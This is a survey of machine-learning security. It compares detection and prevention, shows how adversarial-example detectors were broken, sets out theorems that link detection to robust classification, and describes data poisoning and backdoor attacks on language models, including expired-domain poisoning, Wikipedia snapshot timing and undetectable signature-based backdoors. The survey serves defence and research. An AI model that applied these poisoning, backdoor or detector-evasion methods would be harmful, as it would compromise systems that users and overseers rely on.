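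There is a similar dispute about poisoned records. Biggio and Roli argue that poison must differ from the rest of the training data to have any effect, so defenders can look for outliers. Miller and colleagues describe an attack designed to get round such a filter by packing the poisoned records close together so that they didn't look like outliers. They think the experiment overstated the damage, because the attacker designed the poison with the same test records that were used to measure its effect. The attack still shows that poisoned records can differ from the clean data without being isolated from one another.

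To detect poisoning, the defender also needs a reliable baseline for what is normal. If the bank has an older dataset it knows is clean, it can check whether adding new records to the training data makes the scorer less accurate on that older dataset. Miller and colleagues consider the problem harder when no part of the data is known to be clean. In a 2018 workshop talk, summarised in the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), Rao of IBM said that the best methods then available for detecting backdoors required trusted training data.

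### Who pays, and how failure comes to light

If robust training makes the bank's scorer less accurate, the scorer wrongly holds more genuine customers' payments every day, even when nobody is attacking, and the bank can't tell which of those holds the training caused. A detector's false alarms affect only the people it flags, and the bank has a list of them. Suppose the mail assistant's 10,000 users have it make 20,000 genuine payments a day. A rule against all payments would take the feature away from every user, while a detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would interrupt 200 genuine payments a day.

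Preventive defences don't always reduce a model's accuracy more than detectors do. Encryption doesn't reduce it at all, while some detectors do. Miller and colleagues describe a detector that uses a second neural network to reconstruct each image and rejects any that the network reconstructs badly. Even with no attack, it lowered accuracy on a standard set of small photographs from 90.6 to 86.8 per cent.

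A preventive defence can fail without any visible sign. A fraudulent payment that evades the bank's robust scorer gets a low score, just as a genuine one would, and the bank finds out when the victim reports it two weeks later. Backdoors can also go unnoticed because, as Rao noted, models containing them perform well on standard tests.

A detector can miss the same payment, but it has to collect information to classify it. If the bank keeps that information, the bank can search for similar payments after the first victim calls. Preventive software can provide evidence too, for example by recording every payment request that a permission rule refuses.

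How fast a defence can change depends mostly on whether it is part of the model. Changing a robust scorer means another long training run and new tests. Adding a fraudulent merchant to a detector's signature list takes minutes, but so does changing a permission rule, which is preventive. An anomaly detector can be slow to adapt. When Christmas shopping changes what is normal, the bank must either collect new data or put up with the extra alarms.

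### Defending against past and future attacks

Biggio and Roli divide defences into reactive ones, which counter past attacks, and proactive ones, which anticipate future attacks. A reactive defender detects new attacks promptly, retrains the model often and has experts check its decisions. A proactive defender simulates attacks and builds countermeasures before releasing the system.

Detection and prevention can each be reactive or proactive, and Biggio and Roli put attack detection under both. The bank is reactive when it lists the merchants from last month's frauds, and proactive when it sets up an anomaly detector before anyone has attacked. Preventive training can likewise use last week's reported frauds or simulated ones.

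Biggio and Roli write that reactive defences can be more convenient and effective than purely proactive ones in some applications, though they can't prevent attacks that nobody has seen before. Normally somebody has to suffer the first attack, but a honeypot, a service that its owner deliberately leaves vulnerable to collect new attacks, can sometimes take that victim's place.

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, use "proactive" and "reactive" differently. They compare proactive security to thickening the walls of a vault, because it increases the time and effort an attacker needs. They compare reactive security to installing an alarm, because it aims to shorten the time it takes to notice an attack and repair the system.

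Sethi and colleagues also argue that prevention and detection can conflict. A strict classifier that accepts only a narrow range of inputs is harder to evade, but an attack that does get through has to look almost exactly like legitimate data, so it is harder to detect and harder to separate out when the defender retrains. They suggest a simpler classifier that keeps some informative features hidden, so that an attacker who learns to fool it doesn't learn everything about legitimate inputs.

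For example, the bank could leave delivery addresses out of its scorer and monitor them separately. A thief who had worked out which amounts and hours the scorer accepts wouldn't know to imitate honest customers' addresses too. But the weaker scorer would let more fraud through at first, and the plan depends on a secret, which goes against the principle of open design.

### The moving border between detection and prevention

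Whether a measure counts as detection or prevention also depends on which part of the system the defender wants to protect. Suppose a check examines every payment the mail assistant's model proposes and rejects any that looks unrelated to the user's request. If a hidden instruction makes the model propose a payment to a thief, the attack on the model has already succeeded, and the check detects it. For the whole system, the same check is prevention, because no money leaves the account. If the check ran the next morning, after the payment had gone through, it would only be detection.

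The bank's scorer is similar in that it detects fraud, and the bank prevents losses by holding the payments it flags. Evasion is therefore an attack on a detector. Like any detector, such a check will still miss some attacks and stop some honest payments, even if it is called "prevention".

Miller and colleagues propose a defence against membership inference that also combines detection with prevention. Before answering a query, the system checks whether the submitted record matches one in its training set. If it does, the system still gives the correct answer but randomises the confidence figures so that they don't reveal the record's membership. An attacker can alter the record slightly to avoid a match, but a large enough alteration may also remove the unusually high confidence that identifies training records. Miller and colleagues suggest studying this trade-off in future experiments.

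A detector can also trigger a preventive measure. Discussing attacks on voice assistants, Miller and colleagues note that safeguards such as a second login step can be burdensome, and that a system could require them only after it detects an attack. Users would then avoid the extra work most of the time, but the safeguard wouldn't stop attacks that the detector missed.

### Coverage by type of attack

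In the table below, a measure counts as a detector if it works by judging whether something looks like an attack, even if it acts early enough to prevent any loss. The entries describe what each kind of defence can address, not how often it succeeds. Miller and colleagues' review covers every row except prompt injection.

| Attack | What preventive defences cover | What detectors cover |
|---|---|---|
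| Evasion | Changes to an input within a stated limit | Inputs unlike normal data; repeated attempts to find a change that works |
| Poisoning | A limited number of bad records; people whom access rules keep out | Records that stand out; a loss of accuracy on trusted data |
| Backdoor | Tampering by people whom access rules keep out | Suspicious training records; signs of hidden behaviour in a finished model; inputs that carry the trigger |
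| Model extraction | The number of answers a user can get, and their detail | Queries unlike ordinary use, from one account or several |
| Leaks of training data | The influence of any one record; the detail in the model's answers | Queries that closely match training records |
| Prompt injection | Actions that fixed rules forbid, whatever the text contains | Text that looks like hidden instructions; actions that don't fit the user's request |

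## Is detecting a manipulated input easier than classifying it correctly?

Detecting a doctored photograph looks easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong, while a robust classifier has to identify what the photograph showed before the attacker changed it. By 2017, several research groups had switched to detection because classifiers kept failing on altered inputs.

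### Ten detectors, all defeated

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined the ten methods in the first seven papers that proposed such detectors, and all ten failed. The tests used small images from two standard datasets, MNIST (grey handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes).

In some of the attacks, the attacker didn't know that a detector existed but used a stronger method than most of the designers had tested against. The method searches step by step for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong answer. Against this method, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. For example, a detector that monitors a network's inner layers caught 99 per cent of images from simpler attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini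 and Wagner could train caught 81 per cent, with a false alarm rate of 28 per cent.

An attacker who knows the detector can treat "flagged" as one more class. For images with ten possible labels, the attacker builds a function with the classifier's ten outputs and an eleventh that is the largest whenever the detector would raise an alarm. The attacker then runs the same search as before on this function, and any image it finds fools both the classifier and the detector. One network trained to recognise altered digits caught 98 per cent of them when the attacker didn't know about it, but the informed attack succeeded every time. The average change to an image, measured as straight-line distance, only had to grow from 2.05 to 2.31.

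Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One flagged altered digits because they differed from the originals on certain statistical measures. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the original images and slightly above zero in the altered ones. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged, and the photographs have no such border. Another detector measured how typical the network's internal activity for an image was of that image's class. By this measure, 80 per cent of the altered photographs looked more typical than the originals.

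The best of the ten detectors runs each image through the network 30 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. The first informed attack largely failed, as the detector still caught 60 per cent of the images. Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack so that each image had to fool many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98 per cent of the time. A team that stopped after the first attack would have reported a working defence. The detector forced the attacker to make changes to the images about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

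Hiding the detector's parameters wouldn't have helped much either. In one test, the attacker trained a substitute system on different digits. Images altered to fool the substitute also fooled the real system 98 per cent of the time, with changes only 4 per cent larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

### Two ways to measure failure

An eleventh detector might succeed where ten failed, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to doubt it. The argument needs an exact measure of failure for both detectors and classifiers.

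The measure for an ordinary classifier, which must label every input, is robust risk (100 per cent minus robust accuracy).

Let g be a detector that can either give a label or reject the input. It fails on a test input if it gets the unaltered version wrong, or if some permitted change leads it to accept the input with a wrong label:

robust risk with detection(ε) = share of test inputs (x, y) for which g(x) ≠ y, or some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has g(x′) neither y nor "reject"

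Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose g has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr proved that g can then serve as a component of a classifier f whose robust risk is at most β at distance ε/2. The new classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is no higher than the detector's. When f receives an input x′, it works as follows:

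1. Run g on x′. If g gives a label, output that label.
2. If g rejects x′, search the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for an input z that g accepts, and output g's label for z.
3. If there is no such z, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose g is robust up to distance ε on a test input x with label y. An attacker changes x to x′, at most ε/2 away. If g gives x′ a label, the label must be y, because x′ is within ε of x.

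If g rejects x′, the search is certain to find something, since x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and g accepts x. The search may find some other input z first, but z can't be far from x. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from x to z is never longer than the route through x′:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within this distance, g either rejects an input or labels it y. Since g accepted z, it must label z as y. The new classifier is therefore correct on every test input where g is robust, so its robust risk is at most β.

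An example on a number line shows why the distance has to be halved. Let x be 10 and ε be 4, so the detector's guarantee covers everything from 6 to 14. If the attacker moves the input to 12, the classifier searches from 10 to 14, where every accepted input has the right label. If the attacker moves it to 13, the classifier searches from 11 to 15 and may find 14.5, which is outside the guarantee.

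The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of fields a thief has altered in a payment, which suits the bank better than changes in brightness. A detector robust to any four altered fields would yield a scorer robust to any two.

### The same idea in error-correcting codes

Engineers have long known a similar result about sending messages over noisy lines. Suppose a sender repeats every bit five times, so the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. If noise flips between one and four bits, the receiver always detects the error because the message is no longer valid. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearer valid message, which is reliable only if noise has flipped at most two bits.

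In Tramèr's version, the unaltered image is the valid message and the attacker's change is the noise. Unlike the receiver of a coded message, which has a list of all the valid messages, the classifier has no list of unaltered images and has to search for an acceptable one nearby.

### From a classifier back to a detector

The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier f with robust risk β at distance ε/2, Tramèr builds a detector whose robust risk with detection is at most β at distance ε. The detector runs f on the input, then searches within ε/2 for any input that f labels differently. If one exists, the detector rejects the original input; otherwise, it outputs f's label.

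Suppose f is robust on x, meaning it correctly classifies everything within ε/2 of x, and an attacker moves x to an x′ up to ε away. The detector accepts x′ with a wrong label only if f gives that label to everything within ε/2 of x′. But the point halfway between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both, so f labels it correctly, and the detector can't accept x′ with a wrong label. Such a halfway point always exists under the usual distances between images.

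This detector may reject many unaltered images. It accepts one only if f gives the same label to all nearby images, so its accuracy on unaltered images falls to f's robust accuracy. A certified classifier can check this quickly, because it comes with a proof that the label is the same for all nearby images. But the proof sometimes fails even when the labels are all the same, and the detector then rejects those inputs as well.

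### A search too long to run

The constructed classifier would take too long to run in practice. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If each number can move by up to four steps in either direction, it has up to nine possible values, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, candidates to search. When g is a neural network, no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an acceptable one.

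Even so, Tramèr argues that a slow robust classifier would be a breakthrough, because nobody knows how to get more robustness from unlimited computing time alone. The construction uses no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack data. Adversarial training reaches 100 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one artificial task, robust classification takes more data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available.

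This part of the argument is a judgement about the state of the field, and Tramèr concedes that the question is open. Other researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard. The theorem doesn't show that detection is also hard on these tasks, because a fast detector would imply only a slow robust classifier. Detection could therefore require less computation, which would matter to a bank that scores a million payments a day.

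### Ninety per cent at twice the distance

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. One team announces a classifier with 90 per cent robust accuracy when an attacker can shift every colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Experts would be suspicious, because the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79 per cent. Another team announces a detector that reaches 90 per cent at 8 steps. Few experts would object, since people expect detection to be easier. But by the theorem, the detector implies a slow classifier that matches the first claim, with 90 per cent robust accuracy at 4 steps, which would cut the best classifier's failure rate from about 21 to 10 per cent.

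The 79 per cent figure dates from 2021. Anyone applying this check to a new detector should use the current best result, and the higher that result is, the less surprising a given claim becomes.

In the same measurements, the best classifier at the time had a robust accuracy of about 85 per cent at 2 steps and 79 per cent at 4. A detector that did better than 85 per cent at 4 steps would imply a new record for classifiers at 2 steps. Letting the system reject inputs could therefore add about six percentage points at 4 steps before a claimed result became surprising. That gain is real, but far smaller than many designers of detectors have reported.

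### What 14 published detectors implied

To check real claims, Tramèr took 14 published detectors and calculated what each one implied. Many papers gave only separate error rates, so he added them up:

robust risk with detection ≤ false alarm rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate

For a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021, the sum for CIFAR-10 was 20 + 19 + 5 = 44 per cent, which leaves a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56 per cent. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10 per cent at half the distance. The detector's results on handwritten digits were even less plausible, because the permitted change was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore have turned one digit into another.

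Of the 14 detectors, 12 had results that implied a classifier better than the best one known. One of those 12 came from Miller and colleagues, whose review argues for detection. Its results implied a classifier with 75 per cent robust accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier had 30 per cent.

The implied improvement varied greatly. For one detector tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was only from 5 to 7 per cent. The 14 detectors aren't a random sample, because Tramèr chose them partly because their results were easy to convert. Most had faced only fixed attacks, and he treated those results as estimates of the worst case. Their designers may not have meant to claim such an improvement, but a reader who relied on the reported figures against an adaptive attacker would have been assuming it.

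The comparison doesn't prove any particular result wrong, but other researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks, as one would expect from the calculation.

Certified defences provide a cleaner test because their figures come with proofs. One certified classifier achieved 39 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 4 steps and 33 per cent at 8. A certified detector by a different team achieved 37 per cent at 8 steps and 32 per cent at 16. The detector thus nearly matched the classifier at twice as many steps, which Tramèr takes as support for the factor of two, at least with existing techniques.

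### Without a limit on the change

The theorem doesn't help much with the mail assistant. A stranger who hides instructions in an email writes the whole email, so there is no original to measure a distance from. The assistant also writes replies, and an email can have many good replies.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study attackers who may send any input at all. The defender first trains a model and gives it to the attacker. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs, and the defender responds. Everyone has limited computing time and a limited number of training samples. The defender must rarely flag ordinary inputs, and can defend the system in either of two ways:

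| Defence | What the defender returns | When it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| By detection | An alarm or no alarm | The original model's answers are right, or the defender raises an alarm |
| By mitigation | New answers, and an alarm or no alarm | The new answers are right, or the defender raises an alarm |

If a defender can detect attacks on a classification task, they can also mitigate them, and vice versa. Returning the original model's answers along with an alarm already counts as mitigation. A defender who can mitigate attacks can detect them by calculating new answers and raising an alarm if these differ from the original model's. Each input has only one right label, so if the new answers are right, any difference means the original model has made a mistake.

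This conversion is fast, unlike Tramèr's construction, but it proves less about the value of rejecting inputs because both defences may raise an alarm instead of answering. Gluch and Goldwasser also assume that the defender trained the model honestly, since a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will reveal.

### A task where only mitigation works

Comparing answers does not work when a question has many right answers. If the assistant drafted two good replies to the same email, they would almost certainly differ, so a detector that compared drafts would flag nearly everything.

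That alone doesn't rule out a cleverer detector, but in April 2025 Gluch and Goldwasser ruled one out for a specially constructed task. Each input in the task has a difficulty level k, and a valid answer is another input whose level is at least k + √k, rounded down. A model needs about k training samples to answer inputs up to level k. Half of all inputs are encrypted, which hides their level.

Suppose the defender trains on a million samples. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each of the model's answers back to it as the next, harder input. After roughly 2,000 rounds, the difficulty level is around a million and the model starts to fail. The attacker then encrypts the first input the model can't answer and sends it. To a detector, it looks like any other encrypted input.

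A defender can mitigate the attack without recognising it. The defender draws about 1,000 fresh samples, roughly the square root of the original million, and uses them to compute a valid answer without decrypting the input. These figures leave out the theorem's constant factors. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it.

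In July 2025, Gluch and Goldwasser added a second task, in which computing time is limited instead of samples. The two tasks show that detection can be impossible where mitigation works, but both are artificial, so the same may not be true of a practical task such as answering email.

### The 2026 version

A revised version appeared in October 2026 with a new title and a third author. Gluch, Goldwasser and their co-author now distinguish defences that fix their model and alarm rule in advance from "active" ones that compute further after the input arrives. In the generative tasks, the active defence succeeds where every fixed defence fails.

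Every learnable classification task provably has either a fixed defence or a "transferable attack", once the stronger side has roughly the square of the other side's resources. A transferable attack produces inputs that look ordinary but fool every defender of limited size.

One example shows how detection and classification can fail together. Each input contains an unencrypted label, 0 or 1, followed by an encryption of the correct label. In ordinary inputs the two labels match, so a model can classify an input by reading the unencrypted one. The attacker replaces the unencrypted label with a random one, which is wrong half the time. Without the key, a defender can't tell whether the labels match, and so can't correct the answer or detect the attack.

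Experiments with real models give mixed support for defences that compute after the input arrives. A 2022 study by Croce and colleagues, cited in the new version, tested such defences for images with adaptive attacks. None did better than the fixed defences, and all made the system slower. Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that language models that reason before answering resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer. The exceptions included attacks that cut the reasoning short.

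### When refusing to answer helps

In some settings, a guarantee is possible only with a reject option. Suppose a payment at the bank is fraudulent exactly when it exceeds some unknown cutoff. In the training data, all payments up to $200 are genuine, all those above $600 are fraudulent, and none fall in between. An attacker sends a payment of $400. A scorer that must classify it could be wrong whichever label it gives, because the cutoff could be above or below $400.

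A scorer that may abstain declines to classify payments between $200 and $600 and is never wrong about the rest. It rarely abstains on honest customers' payments, because if they often made payments in that range, some would have been in the training data and the gap would be narrower.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2020. Their learner receives the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it answers, and may abstain on any of them. It makes few errors on the inputs it labels and rarely abstains on natural ones, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Gluch and Goldwasser regard this as essentially the same as their defence by detection.

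The guarantee applies to rules with a bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules that use a single cutoff have a VC dimension of 1. Gluch et al. likewise report in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that tasks of bounded VC dimension allow defences against all attackers. Large neural networks can represent far more complicated rules, so they would need far more data for such a guarantee.

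This result is consistent with Tramèr's theorem, which assumes that the attacker starts from an ordinary input and stays close to it. The right answer is then still nearby, and a search could find it. The attacker with the $400 payment instead chose a region where the training data contain no answer.

### What one input can't show

Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover attacks that lack a suitable measure of distance. Tramèr's example is a patch stuck onto an image. People usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. The proof fails for patches because that measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

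It also assumes that the detector judges each input by its content alone. Suppose the bank rejects a purchase because the same card was used for four odd purchases within the past hour. The constructed classifier would look for a similar purchase that the detector accepts, but after those four purchases the detector would reject all the similar ones too, so the search would find nothing and the classifier would have to guess. A detector that examines a sequence of events can therefore work well without implying that a good classifier exists.

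The same is true of a detector that checks where data came from. If a fraud report carries an invalid digital signature, the bank can reject it regardless of its wording. The theorem also doesn't cover victims' reports, because they reach the bank days after it has approved the payments. They can't stop those payments, but they can reveal a fraud that looked ordinary at the time.

Finally, Tramèr's measure counts every rejection of an altered input as a success. For the bank, each rejection may mean a held payment and a phone call. The extortionist in the bank's threat analysis wants genuine customers refused, and a detector that rejected every genuine payment altered on its way to the bank would achieve that.

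## Can tampering be found before a model is put into use?

Before a model goes into use, its owner can spend days comparing whole datasets and running millions of tests, whereas a detector that checks card payments as they arrive has a fraction of a second for each one. Tramèr's theorem doesn't limit these earlier checks because it concerns altered inputs. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the poisoner has to choose the poisoned records first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the model trained on it. Poisoning can still be hard to detect because there may be very few poisoned records to find.

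### How little poison is enough

Many image datasets are too large to distribute, or contain pictures that the datasets' makers have no right to copy, so the makers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some of those addresses belong to expired domains. Anyone who buys such a domain can put a new picture at the listed address, and later users will download it under the old caption. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

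The team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets. They served no pictures from these domains, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 LAION-400M images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60 per cent of cases.

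Their other attack uses Wikipedia, where editors undo most vandalism quickly. Language model developers train on periodic copies of the site, made by a program that copies the articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before the program reaches an article stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have got such edits into 6.5 per cent of the English articles, though they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that.

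If attackers had to poison a fixed share of a model's training data, they would need more poisoned samples as datasets grew, which would make the largest models harder to attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, normally 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

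The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became when the trigger was present. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers trained a finished model further. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

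Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also thinks the attackers' main problem is getting any particular document into the training set, rather than the number of documents they need.

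Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown that a more harmful backdoor can survive clean training. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used to train models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger was a certain kind of ordinary file path, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

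Later training weakens some kinds of poison much more than others. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison planted in public discussions to make a model favour one name over another. After training on sample requests and answers, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, but they measured a reaction to a specific trigger rather than a general preference, so neither trend is a safe guide to other kinds of poison.

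### Would anyone bother?

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average firm. They put its probability near zero, partly because an attacker who has to change a lot of data could do more harm in other ways. They reviewed published attack cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, and found no poisoning by an attacker without full inside knowledge. But they had excluded attacks carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay, and the ratings are their own judgement.

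*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6 per cent said outsiders had no access to their training data. Most of the poisoning research it used for comparison assumed an attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the data, which was rarely possible at these firms.

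However, an attacker doesn't need access to a firm's copy of its training data if the data came from the web. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, about 17 per cent took more than half of it from public sources. In the whole sample, 48.1 per cent further trained models from third parties, so they could inherit a backdoor even if their own data was clean.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one, and its new owner was showing advertisements. This is decent evidence that nobody had used this method on those datasets by 2022, but not that nobody had tampered with them in other ways.

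Raff and colleagues' view is most convincing for a firm that trains a small model on its own closed records. Their argument that an attacker must change a lot of data is weaker for language models, since 250 documents have been enough to poison one. Their view also fits the example bank poorly, because outsiders create all its payment records and its attack tree showed that poisoning would be worthwhile for an attacker.

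### Signing data and labels

The earliest check in the pipeline is whether anyone has changed the data since it was collected. Raff and colleagues recommend a digital signature for each data-label pair. A signature is a code computed from the pair with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and verification fails if either the data or the label has changed.

At the bank, a program could sign each payment together with its label, "fraud" or "harmless", and the nightly job could verify every signature before training. If a bribed administrator later changed a label from "fraud" to "harmless", the job would reject the record and the bank could restore the original. Some label changes are legitimate, because customers report fraud two weeks late on average. Each correction needs a new signature, so the check depends on how well the bank controls who may sign.

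Signatures don't help when the data were bad before they were signed. The fraud ring really did make its small payments, and nobody reported them, so the bank would correctly sign them as unreported. Raff and colleagues describe two ways to get around their scheme. An attacker can alter an item before it reaches the labellers, so that it misleads the model even when labelled correctly, or can get a job as a labeller. They suggest giving each item to several labellers, but the bank can't do that because only the cardholder knows whether a payment was genuine.

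Raff and colleagues write that they hadn't seen this strategy discussed, but *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) had proposed something broader. Its signed lists cover the data, the labels, the training software and the finished model, so that a user can trace the model back to its sources. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) deals with the training run itself. Only repeating the entire run gives certainty that nobody interfered, but repeating part of it may still catch tampering. An inspector who repeated 10 of 100 stages at random would have a 10 per cent chance of catching a trainer who had tampered with one. The paper adds that an honest run doesn't rule out malicious training data.

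For web datasets, Carlini and colleagues recommend that the maker publish a hash of each image, and that users discard any download that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. It completely stops the expired-domain attack on images that were good when the maker hashed them, but it also discards a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images that one dataset listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A strict check would therefore discard 62 per cent of the surviving images, even though websites often resize or re-encode pictures for harmless reasons. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can make a poisoned picture that matches it. The check also works only if people run it, and nearly all the third-party download programs for two older datasets ignored the hashes that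 came with them.

Wikipedia has no fixed original to compare a copy with, so Carlini and colleagues suggest that it hold each copy for a day and apply its trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimate that this would raise the share of vandalism removed from 50 to 90 per cent, but it would not remove poisoned text that nobody recognises.

### Statistical tests for poisoned records

When a record was bad at the source, the defender has to judge its content. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, claim a mathematical guarantee for one such test. Like Biggio and Roli, they start from the idea that poisoned data must differ from clean data to be effective, and they argue that a test can always detect the difference. The claimed guarantee applies however much computing power the attacker has.

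The test takes its name from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics based on ranking new data against earlier data. Suppose 99 clean payments and one new payment come from the same source and their order carries no information, a property statisticians call exchangeability. If a program ranks the 100 payments by how unusual they are, the new one has a 1 per cent chance of ranking first. If new payments rank first much more often than that, something about the source has changed.

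The general guarantee is only that a reasonably fast algorithm can recognise an attack with a probability better than guessing. A test that flagged 51 per cent of poisoned datasets and 49 per cent of clean ones would meet this standard. In experiments on labelled images, Esfandiari and colleagues' test did about as well as the best existing methods. On a set of road signs, for example, it missed slightly more poison and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

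The test also needs a source that was clean at some point, and it assumes that clean data are exchangeable. The bank's data aren't, because people spend differently in December than in January, so a change could come from either poisoning or holiday spending. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who alters the training program instead of the data.

The bank's hardest task would be sorting through the flagged payments. The ring makes 1,200 of the 30 million payments in a month. If a test caught all 1,200 and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the rest, the bank would have about 31,200 flagged payments, fewer than 4 per cent of them poisoned. Grouping them by merchant would help, since all the ring's payments go to its own shop.

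### Testing the finished model

A firm that buys a model usually doesn't see the training data, so it can only test the model. Hu and colleagues' results confirm Rao's point that models with backdoors do well on standard tests. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. The poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples when requests didn't contain the trigger.

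The tester therefore has to find the trigger itself, because a similar phrase may not set it off. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their triggers, and the models mostly behaved normally. If the bank's merchant model has a trigger of eight letters and digits, there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possibilities. At a million tests a second, the bank could try them all in 33 days. With a ten-character trigger, the same search would take 116 years.

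Backdoor scanners use a more directed search. A typical one adjusts a candidate string or image patch step by step, looking for a small change that pushes the model towards the same output on many different inputs. This works best when the model has few possible outputs. With an agent, the tester also has to guess what the hidden behaviour might be.

A firm that tests a downloaded model and then trains it further should test it again afterwards, because the training can activate an attack. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack rarely worked on the raw models, which hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation with a user, but it began to work once clean training had taught them that format.

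Hu and colleagues consider the file-path trigger more dangerous than the rare string because it can turn up in the victim's own work without any action by the attacker. It should also be easier for the victim to find. A company that ran the agent on its own files, repeating each task many times, would have a good chance of seeing the strange command before release. The bank can likewise run each new version of the merchant model on the names of its merchants. This would expose a trigger that occurs in real names, but not a secret string that the vendor has not yet used.

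### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better scanner can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. The proof relies on cryptography that experts believe is secure, and a defender who could find the backdoor could also break that cryptography.

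Digital signatures make this possible. Suppose a dishonest vendor designs the merchant model to check whether the last part of a merchant's description is a valid signature on the rest, made with the vendor's secret key. If it is, the model makes the payment look safe. The bank can't produce such a description without the key, so every test it runs gives the same result as it would on an untampered model. The vendor can then sell working descriptions to fraudsters.

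Someone who can read the model's inner workings might notice a signature check. But for some types of model, the 2022 result holds even when the defender can inspect every parameter, because telling the backdoored model from a clean one would take impractically long.

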